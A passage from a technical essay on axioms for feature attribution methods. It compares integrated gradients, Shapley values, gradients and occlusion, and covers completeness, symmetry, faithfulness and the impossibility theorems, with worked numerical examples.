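$$\|A(f, x) - A(g, x)\|_2 \le L_x \,\max_y |f(y) - g(y)|.$$

All features lie between 0 and 1. Around any point $z$, a smooth model is a constant plus a linear function plus a remainder $R$ that depends on the curvature:

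$$f(y) = f(z) + \nabla f(z)^\top (y - z) + R(y).$$

Linearity allows each part to be scored separately. Constants score zero by sensitivity (b). A term $a_j y_j$ depends on one feature, so completeness gives that feature the whole difference $a_j(x_j - x'_j)$. Writing $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the result is

$$A(f, x) = \nabla f(z) \odot (x - x') + A(R, x).$$

With $z = x$, the first term is gradient times the difference between input and baseline. Let $M$ be the largest curvature of $f$, measured by the operator norm of its matrix of second derivatives. The squared distance between two points is at most $d$, so $R$ is never larger than $Md/2$, and continuity in the model then gives

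$$\|A(R, x)\|_2 \le \frac{L_x\, d\, M}{2}.$$

For a linear model, $M = 0$ and every such method returns exactly the same scores. How much the bound restricts a curved model depends on $L_x$. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove results that give $L_x = 2\sqrt d$ for the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Each Shapley score is an average of differences between two outputs, so if no output changes by more than $\epsilon$, no score changes by more than $2\epsilon$.

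With that constant, the bound is $d^{3/2}M$. For $x_1x_2$ it is about 2.83, since $M = 1$ and $d = 2$. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives $(1, 1)$ and the Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, so the two are about 0.71 apart. But the bound also allows $(2, -1)$, which is complete but makes no sense as a division of credit. For an image of 10,000 pixels, the bound is a million times $M$.

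IG is not covered by the theorem at all, although Taimeskhanov and Garreau present their result as valid for every method that satisfies the 2017 axioms. A tiny ripple in the model can change IG enormously. Add

$$g(x) = \epsilon \sin\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

to any two-feature model. The output never changes by more than $\epsilon$. Along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, however, the slopes of $g$ are $1/\epsilon$ and $-1/\epsilon$, and IG adds exactly these numbers to the scores. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, outputs move by at most 0.01 and scores by 100 and −100. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated networks in order to produce arbitrary gradient-based scores.

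The conclusion still holds for IG, by a different argument. Along the straight path, the gradient differs from its value at $x$ by at most $M$ times the distance from $x$. Averaging over the path puts IG within $M\sqrt d/2$ of gradient times the difference, a much tighter bound than the theorem's. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, this bound equals the actual distance, 0.71.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing their kinks and then reducing the smoothing to zero. The scores may converge, but the bound stops being useful. For the smoothed maximum $f_\beta$ from the discussion of continuity, $M = \beta/2$, which grows without limit as $f_\beta$ approaches the true maximum. So the theorem does not show that every complete method shares the known faults of gradient times input on deep networks.

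### Models that agree only on real data

Lin and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of implementation invariance. The weak version is the 2017 axiom. The strong version requires equal scores for any two models that agree on every realistic input, which seems reasonable if the models will only be used on such inputs.

The strong version conflicts with completeness and sensitivity (b) when features depend on each other. Suppose that $x_1 = x_2$ in all real data, and compare the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, completeness and sensitivity (b) give $(1, 0)$ for $f$ and $(0, 1)$ for $g$. But the models agree on all real data, so the strong version requires both to have the same scores.

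A Shapley value can satisfy the strong version if it averages the output over realistic values of a missing feature, given the features that are present, instead of setting the missing feature to its baseline. Both features then get equal credit in both models, which breaks sensitivity (b) because $f$ never uses $x_2$. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature would want the attributions $(1, 0)$. But Lin and colleagues report that methods that fill in unrealistic values also have a weakness for this check, because a developer can modify a model to hide its use of a sensitive feature from SHAP and LIME.

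*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for rankings of collinear features, which carry nearly the same information. Equally good models can rely on either of two such features, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across all of them and complete. Here, "complete" means that the ranking decides between every pair of features, not that scores add up. A computer has checked the four-line proof. The conflict matters for claims about which features are important in general. When explaining one model's prediction, one can give up stability with little loss, because $f$ and $g$ do use different features.

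### Building scores up from boxes

The alternative that Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeps only linearity and starts from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. For two features and the box $(a, b] \times (c, d]$, they propose

$$A_1 = (d - c) \text{ if } x_1 \in (a, b], \qquad A_2 = (b - a) \text{ if } x_2 \in (c, d],$$

and zero otherwise. The lengths serve as weights. If the box covers nearly the whole range of $x_2$, then $x_2$ almost always satisfies its condition, and $x_1$ should get most of the credit.

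A fine grid of such boxes can approximate any continuous model. Adding up the scores of the boxes and refining the grid gives

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\, dy,$$

the averages that statisticians plot as partial dependence. This assumes a form of continuity in the model, so that the scores converge along with the approximation.

Choosing scores for the boxes is as arbitrary as choosing an axiom. The scores chosen here break sensitivity (b), because the unused second feature scores $1/2$ in the earlier example $f = x_1$. Subtracting the model's average output from both scores gives $(x_1 - 1/2,\; 0)$ and restores sensitivity (b) for every model with two features. The framework gives no reason to prefer either rule.

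Taimeskhanov and Garreau are open about this freedom. By a classical theorem, every method that is linear and continuous in the model has the form

$$A_j(f, x) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y),$$

where the measure $\mu_{j,x}$ assigns a positive or negative weight to each part of the input space. Choosing a method means choosing these measures. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline fits the formula, with all the weight on the inputs that mix features of $x$ and $x'$. The framework therefore includes a method that satisfies the very axioms they call too restrictive, but it excludes IG, which is not continuous in the model.

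They propose choosing between measures by optimising a test of quality, and they work through the example of recall, the share of truly important features whose scores exceed a threshold. Calculating recall requires knowing which features are important. Recall also doesn't penalise high scores for unimportant features, so a method can achieve perfect recall by scoring every feature above the threshold.

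### Completeness for every group of features

Completeness concerns the effect of changing all the features at once. Ancona and colleagues extend it to smaller groups with a property called *sensitivity-n*. For every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set must add up to the change in output on setting those features to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with the features in } S \text{ set to } 0).$$

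This is completeness with a zero baseline when $n = d$. When $n = 1$, it describes occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop in output.

No attribution method can satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2 for a product of two features. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so sensitivity-1 requires the scores $(1, 1)$, which sum to 2. Removing both features also lowers the output by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires the scores to sum to 1. The sums differ because the two individual drops count the interaction between the features twice.

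Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study all satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear. Their proof wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model has a pair of interacting features. The model $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is nonlinear, but its features don't interact, and both occlusion and IG give $(x_1^2, x_2^2)$, which satisfies sensitivity-n for every $n$. The theorem still holds because gradient times input gives $(2x_1^2, 2x_2^2)$, which does not. Interaction matters for choosing axioms because no method can satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2 when the effect of removing two features together differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

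Since methods cannot satisfy the property exactly, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and correlated the sums of the scores with the changes in output. They then averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset. The tasks included handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

Occlusion was best for very small sets, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. IG and DeepLIFT did better on large sets. So the best method depended on how many features were removed, just as the answer for $x_1x_2$ depends on whether one removes one feature or both. But on a shallow network for film reviews, which behaved almost like a linear model, all methods agreed and had correlations close to 1 for nearly every $n$.

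The image results also depend on the encoding. Ancona and colleagues scaled the digits so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1. Setting a pixel to zero therefore turns it grey, so "removing" a black background pixel adds a grey dot to the picture. With a baseline of −1, removal would erase the strokes and leave the background unchanged, and the correlations could well be different.

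## How to decide which requirements are necessary

When two requirements conflict, at least one must be dropped, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. Researchers have defended their axioms by giving examples, by proving that only one method satisfies a set of axioms, by deriving requirements from a definition of faithfulness, and by showing that a requirement helps with some task. These arguments don't all favour the same methods. Uniqueness theorems usually single out IG or the Shapley value, while one derivation from faithfulness leads to the gradient.

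### Intuition from examples

Most axioms are introduced with an example in which violating them looks absurd. A rule that credits every prediction to the top-left pixel is obviously wrong, and it violates sensitivity (b) because it credits that pixel even when the model ignores it. The case for implementation invariance is similar. As *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* recounts, Sundararajan and colleagues start from the everyday idea that attribution assigns blame or credit for an output to the input features. If so, the way the network is implemented shouldn't affect the attribution.

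Examples are more useful for ruling out bad methods than for choosing between the remaining ones. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, IG gives scores of $(1, 0)$ and the Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, and both look reasonable.

Intuitions can also contradict each other. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that the gradient, LRP, IG, the Shapley value and LIME give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity that the model predicts. Suppose we want to predict a signal $s$ from two measurements, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $n$ is noise unrelated to $s$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. If $s = 3$ and $n = 2$, the input is $(5, 2)$, and IG with a zero baseline gives $(5, -2)$. It seems odd to give weight to $x_2$, which contains no information about the signal on its own. But with the baseline $(5, 0)$, only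 $x_2$ changes and the output falls from 5 to 3, so sensitivity (a) requires a nonzero score for $x_2$.

Both intuitions are sound, but they concern different questions. An engineer checking the model needs the −2 because the model does subtract $x_2$. A medical researcher looking for disease markers would be wrong to read the −2 as evidence that $x_2$ is a marker.

It is also unclear how widely people share these intuitions. Sarpong and Commey consider it an open question which axioms people endorse and whether explanations that satisfy those axioms are more useful.

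### Uniqueness theorems

A uniqueness theorem states that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms. This helps people choose a method because they can often judge a general rule more easily than a particular set of scores. If several lists lead to the same method, the case for it depends less on any one disputed axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four such theorems for integrated gradients (IG).

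The theorem for the Shapley value is easy to follow with two features. Let $v_1$ be the rise in output when feature 1 alone switches from baseline to input, $v_2$ the same for feature 2, and $v_{12}$ the rise when both switch. One can split this behaviour into three parts:

- a rise of $v_1$ that occurs whenever feature 1 is on,
- a rise of $v_2$ that occurs whenever feature 2 is on,
- an interaction of $v_{12} - v_1 - v_2$ that occurs only when both are on.

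Each of the first two parts depends on a single feature, so completeness and sensitivity (b) give it entirely to that feature. Linearity allows the scores of the parts to be added. With a share $q$ of the interaction going to feature 1, the result is

$$A_1 = v_1 + q\,(v_{12} - v_1 - v_2), \qquad A_2 = v_2 + (1 - q)(v_{12} - v_1 - v_2).$$

Symmetry then sets $q = 1/2$. In the earlier example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, the function rises by 125 when only $x_1$ changes, by 1 when only $x_2$ changes, and by 216 when both change. The interaction is therefore $216 - 125 - 1 = 90$, and splitting it equally gives scores of 170 and 46.

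This proof assumes that scores depend only on the model's outputs at inputs that mix features of $x$ and $x'$. IG satisfies the same four axioms but also uses the model's slopes between those points. Its scores of 180 and 36 split the interaction into 55 and 35. The Shapley value is therefore unique only within a class of methods that excludes IG.

The theorems for IG have the same limitation. One of them covers only methods that integrate gradients along a single path, so it excludes the Shapley value, which averages over several paths from baseline to input, one for each order in which the features can be switched. Sarpong and Commey object that each characterisation fixes both the class of methods and the path in advance. They are right about the class, but the path is sometimes a conclusion. In one theorem, affine scale invariance and symmetry imply that it is straight.

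Even within its class, a theorem can leave many choices undecided. Sarpong and Commey discuss a version by Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP. This version derives the Shapley value from completeness, a score of zero for unchanged features, and consistency. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination with other features. But the theorem applies only after someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent. One can set absent features to a baseline or fill in values that are realistic given the other features, and these choices differ in whether an unused duplicate of a feature receives credit.

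A uniqueness theorem shows that a list of axioms is enough to single out a method, but not that a good explanation needs any axiom on the list.

### Deriving requirements from faithfulness

Deriving the axioms from a definition of faithfulness would be more convincing. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, try this for differentiable classifiers with continuous features. They reject the common practice of equating faithfulness with how well a simple local model predicts the original model's outputs. Suppose a credit model has learned to give everyone in an ethnic group a low score, and most members of that group have low incomes. A simple model that uses only income could predict the credit model's outputs well and hide the discrimination.

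Their alternative has two parts. *Qualitative faithfulness* concerns the sign of a score. If feature $i$ has a positive score, raising the feature slightly must raise the output and lowering it slightly must lower the output. If the score is negative, the reverse must hold. This condition covers only slight changes because one sign can't always be correct for changes of every size. In a model based on $x^2$, for example, raising $x$ from −0.5 to 0 lowers the output, but raising it from −0.5 to 1 increases the output. *Quantitative faithfulness* concerns the size of the scores, which they choose to make proportional to the change in output when the feature changes.

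Potyka and colleagues show that methods meeting the first requirement agree with the gradient on the direction of each feature's effect. A method meeting the second is either equivalent to the gradient or based on a worse approximation of the classifier. They conclude that the gradient should be the method of choice in this setting. They also tested several methods on logistic regression, where the true effect of each feature is known. LIME and SHAP could both give unfaithful explanations, although LIME was very robust overall.

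Completeness can't survive this derivation. Take $f(t) = 4t - t^2$ with baseline 0 and input 3. The output rises from 0 to 3, so completeness requires a score of 3. But the curve peaks at $t = 2$ and has a slope of −2 at the input, so qualitative faithfulness forbids a positive score. (Converting the output into a probability changes neither sign.)

The derivation is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on how it defines faithfulness. A definition based on small changes leads almost immediately to the gradient, and someone interested in the whole difference from a baseline has no reason to accept that definition. Qualitative faithfulness also restricts only nonzero scores, so a map of zeros satisfies it. The agreement with the gradient can hold only where a method gives a positive or negative score.

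### Faithful to which changes?

Two papers from 2026 make the dependence on the starting point explicit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. The scores must predict the effect of every intervention in the set to within $\xi$. The model must also have been trained on interventions of that kind, because its response to unfamiliar inputs may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

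Several earlier requirements are special cases of the first condition with $\xi = 0$:

| Changes whose effect the scores must predict | What exact prediction requires |
|---|---|
| A vanishingly small change of one feature | the gradient |
| Setting one feature to its baseline value | occlusion, the drop in output for each feature |
| Setting all features to their baseline values together | completeness |
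| Setting any group of features to baseline values | a model in which the effects of removal simply add up |

For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the scores $(1, 1)$ are perfectly faithful to single removals. They overstate the effect of removing both features by 1, so they are faithful to all removals only if the tolerance is at least 1. This is the same conflict as the one between sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2.

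The condition about training is more unusual. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, whose language model was trained to fill in masked words, so replacing a word with the mask gives it an input like those it saw in training. The condition therefore suits their product, but it also answers a real objection to deletion tests, which often use inputs unlike the training data. Under this condition, two networks with identical outputs on every input could differ in whether their explanations count as faithful, because only one was trained on masked words. This is a problem for anyone who regards implementation invariance as part of faithfulness.

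Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for an input. Common criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria apply to explanations that select a few important words. *Sufficiency* measures how much the output falls when only the selected words remain, so a smaller fall is better. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the output falls when the selected words are deleted, so a larger fall is better.

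A review with three important words shows how they can disagree. Let each $x_i$ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the output be

$$f(x) = 0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3.$$

| Selected word | Fall when only this word remains | Fall when this word is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Word 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both valid measurements here, but they rank the words differently. Word 1 scores higher on sufficiency because it alone keeps the output at 0.6. Word 3 scores higher on comprehensiveness because word 2 can replace word 1, but nothing can replace word 3.

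Shanklin and colleagues regard faithfulness as a shared but incompletely specified requirement. They note that criteria for it differ in the inputs they compare, in the response they count as favourable to the explanation, and in how they combine the results. They want evaluators to justify these choices by the setting in which people will use the explanation. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must list the principal reasons. A bank proposed ranking possible notices of a fixed length by the average Shapley contribution of the reasons in them. The legal setting supports some of the choices behind this procedure and leaves others open.

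If they are right, no axiom follows from faithfulness alone. Justifying an axiom also requires saying which changes to the input matter, and that depends on what the explanation is for.

### Usefulness for a task

A requirement might also be necessary because people can't do some job without it. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) strongly challenges completeness on this ground. It proves that complete and linear methods, such as IG and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves.

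Imagine a loan officer who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's credit score. The officer sees the attribution scores and answers yes or no by some rule, which may involve chance. Two numbers measure the quality of the rule. The true positive rate is the lowest probability of answering yes among all models for which yes is correct. The true negative rate is the lowest probability of answering no among all models for which no is correct. An officer who ignores the scores and says yes with probability $p$ achieves rates of $p$ and $1 - p$, which sum to 1. A method is no better than random guessing if

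$$\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} \le 1$$

for every rule that reads its scores. The theorem requires only a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

The proof depends on finding two models with equal scores and opposite behaviour. With one feature, baseline 0 and input 2, a simple pair is

$$g(t) = \max(0,\; t - 1), \qquad h(t) = \min(2t,\; 3 - t).$$

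Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives both a score of 1. At the input, $g$ has slope 1 and $h$ has slope −1. Any rule that uses only the score must output yes with the same probability $r$ for both models. It is then right about $g$ with probability $r$ and about $h$ with probability $1 - r$, so its two rates can't sum to more than 1.

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The difference $k = g - h$ is zero at 0 and at 2 but has a slope of 2 at the input. Adding $c\,k(x_1)$ to any model in which feature 1 has baseline 0 and input value 2 changes the slope for feature 1 by $2c$. For the added term alone, the features that $k$ doesn't use score zero, and by completeness so does feature 1, so by linearity the model's scores stay the same. Since $c$ can be any number, the scores contain no information about that slope.

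This step needs sensitivity (b) as well as completeness and linearity. For two features, the scores

$$A_1 = f(x) - f(x') + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \qquad A_2 = -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}$$

are complete and linear and reveal the slope exactly. But they can credit feature 2 in a model that never uses it.

For both $g$ and $h$, moving the feature from 2 back to 0 lowers the output by 1, as a complete score of 1 implies. The theorem counts against completeness when people instead use the scores to predict what happens near the input, as they do when seeking recourse or checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature. These uses are common, so the theorem matters in practice, but it doesn't show that IG divides up the output wrongly.

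The gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, and it distinguishes $g$ from $h$. It can still fail to predict the effect of larger changes. If a model's output rises with slope 1 until $t = 2.1$ and falls with slope −1 after that, the gradient at $t = 2$ is positive, but increasing $t$ from 2 to 2.5 lowers the output.

The theorem also describes the worst case, and a trained network may contain nothing like $k$, so the experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* matter for its practical relevance. They cover eight datasets and support defining the task first, then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. This simple approach can outperform many more complex attribution methods. For example, to find out whether raising the feature from 2 to 2.5 helps, one runs the model at 2.5 and gets 1.5 for $g$ and 0.5 for $h$.

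Direct evaluation takes many runs when the question involves many features at once. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six features takes a million runs. Random sampling takes fewer. If 300 random changes produce no exceptions, the user can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes are exceptions. But the user has to decide which changes to sample from, and rare exceptions may still exist. A developer looking for an unknown fault can't define the task so precisely in advance. A heatmap may then help the developer find a question to answer by running the model.

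Later papers don't always report this result accurately. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, which makes it sound like a contradiction between axioms. But IG satisfies those axioms, and the theorem is about what people can learn from its scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says the theorem offers no clear way forward, although the advice to define the task first is one. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves its own impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single features. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, giving a score of 1 to the pair and 0 to each feature alone reproduces the output at all four combinations of input and baseline values, which no two separate scores can do. However, the number of possible groups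 doubles with every additional feature.

The Shapley axioms have drawn similar criticism. Kumar and colleagues (2020) argued that Shapley values don't suit people's goals for explanations. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), whose work Sarpong and Commey describe, used counterexamples to show that the axioms don't make the Shapley value suitable for selecting features.

Selecting the features with the highest scores can go wrong even when the scores satisfy all the Shapley axioms, because dividing credit fairly is a different task from choosing features. Suppose that features 1 and 2 are duplicates, that either of them improves a model's accuracy by 0.6, and that having both adds nothing more. Feature 3 improves accuracy by 0.25 regardless of the others. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. Someone who can keep only two features and picks the two with the highest values gets an improvement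 of 0.6, while features 1 and 3 would have given 0.85.

### No agreed list

Researchers haven't settled on one set of requirements. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues' survey of explainability for language models listed input invariance among the principles for judging faithfulness. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey compared 27 methods in a table of nine axioms: completeness, sensitivity (a) and (b), implementation invariance, consistency, monotonicity, symmetry, linearity and continuity. The table leaves out input invariance. They report randomisation tests in a separate table because they think the results depend on the software, the network and the data as well as the method.

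The main table is useful for a quick comparison, but some of its entries are wrong. It marks IG as continuous because the gradient is integrable, but IG's scores jump for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline. It also marks LRP as continuous, but the scores from LRP's epsilon rule jump for that function too. The gradient has no mark for symmetry, but it satisfies this axiom because two features that can always be swapped without changing the output have equal partial derivatives wherever their values are equal.

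Recommendations differ as much as the lists do. Sarpong and Commey report an emerging consensus in medicine and other high-stakes fields in favour of methods that satisfy completeness and sensitivity (a), such as IG and SHAP. Potyka and colleagues recommend the gradient for continuous data, although it satisfies neither. The choice matters because the methods often disagree. In a study by Krishna and colleagues, cited in the survey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks.

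Sarpong and Commey respond with a reporting checklist of ten items:

1. the model, its training and the output to be explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the scores were processed for display
3. the baseline or the distribution of baselines
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or the sampling strategy
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't
7. the accuracy of the computation, including random seeds
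8. the results of a randomisation test
9. one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply in this setting

Following this list would make many published heatmaps easier to interpret. It would also show that some disagreements are only apparent, such as those between studies that used the same method with different baselines. But no item covers what the reader will use the scores for. Item 6 includes the axioms but not why they matter in that study, and item 9 leaves the choice of faithfulness measure open, although the measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Stating the purpose of the scores would help explain why the axioms matter and which measure to use.

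### Three questions for an axiom

The four grounds suggest a practical test for a proposed requirement:

- Does a violation mislead the reader about the model?
- Can a useless map satisfy the requirement?
- Does the answer depend on the task?

Symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable features that have equal input and baseline values. It is a good axiom to test for necessity because it looks harmless and the uniqueness theorems rely on it.

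A violation usually misleads the reader. For example, one method switches features from baseline to input in the order the data file lists them, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, it gives $(0, 1)$. A reader will conclude that feature 1 made no difference, although removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the file listed the columns in the opposite order, the scores would be $(1, 0)$. Column order has no effect on the model, so the difference is an artefact of the method. Column order affects the scores only when features interact. For $x_1 + x_2$, the method gives $(1, 1)$ in either order.

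Unequal scores can be informative if the reader knows the order of the features. If feature 1 describes a person's schooling and feature 2 a later salary, somebody might want to know what each added when it became available, and the scores $(0, 1)$ show this correctly.

One test of a requirement is whether a useless map can satisfy it. Dividing $f(x) - f(x')$ equally among all the features satisfies symmetry, completeness, linearity and implementation invariance, but it gives every pixel in an image the same score. Only a further axiom such as sensitivity (b) excludes this method.

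Symmetry is also weak because trained networks rarely have two exactly interchangeable features, and the smallest difference between their weights makes the axiom inapplicable. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, symmetry requires $(1/2, 1/2)$ from a complete method. If the model is $\max(1.001x_1, x_2)$ instead, symmetry no longer constrains the scores. IG then gives $(1.001, 0)$, while the Shapley value gives $(0.501, 0.5)$. Both methods satisfy symmetry, but only the Shapley value gives nearly interchangeable features similar scores, because its scores change little when the model changes little. This stability is a separate requirement from symmetry.

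Whether a requirement is necessary depends on the task. Someone dividing credit between two features with the same role has good reason to insist on symmetry, but someone selecting features doesn't, because the most useful ranking of two duplicates puts one near the top and the other at the bottom.

Attributions used for recourse can still satisfy symmetry. Suppose a credit model adds an applicant's savings to an equally large pension that the applicant can't touch. Good advice concerns only the savings. The baseline that Sundararajan and Najmi suggest for such cases gives the pension a score of zero without violating symmetry, because the two features then have different baseline values.

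Symmetry is necessary for dividing credit when the reader has no reason to put one feature before the other, but not for selecting features. For a trained network, it does little to constrain the scores unless small changes to the model also produce only small changes in the scores.
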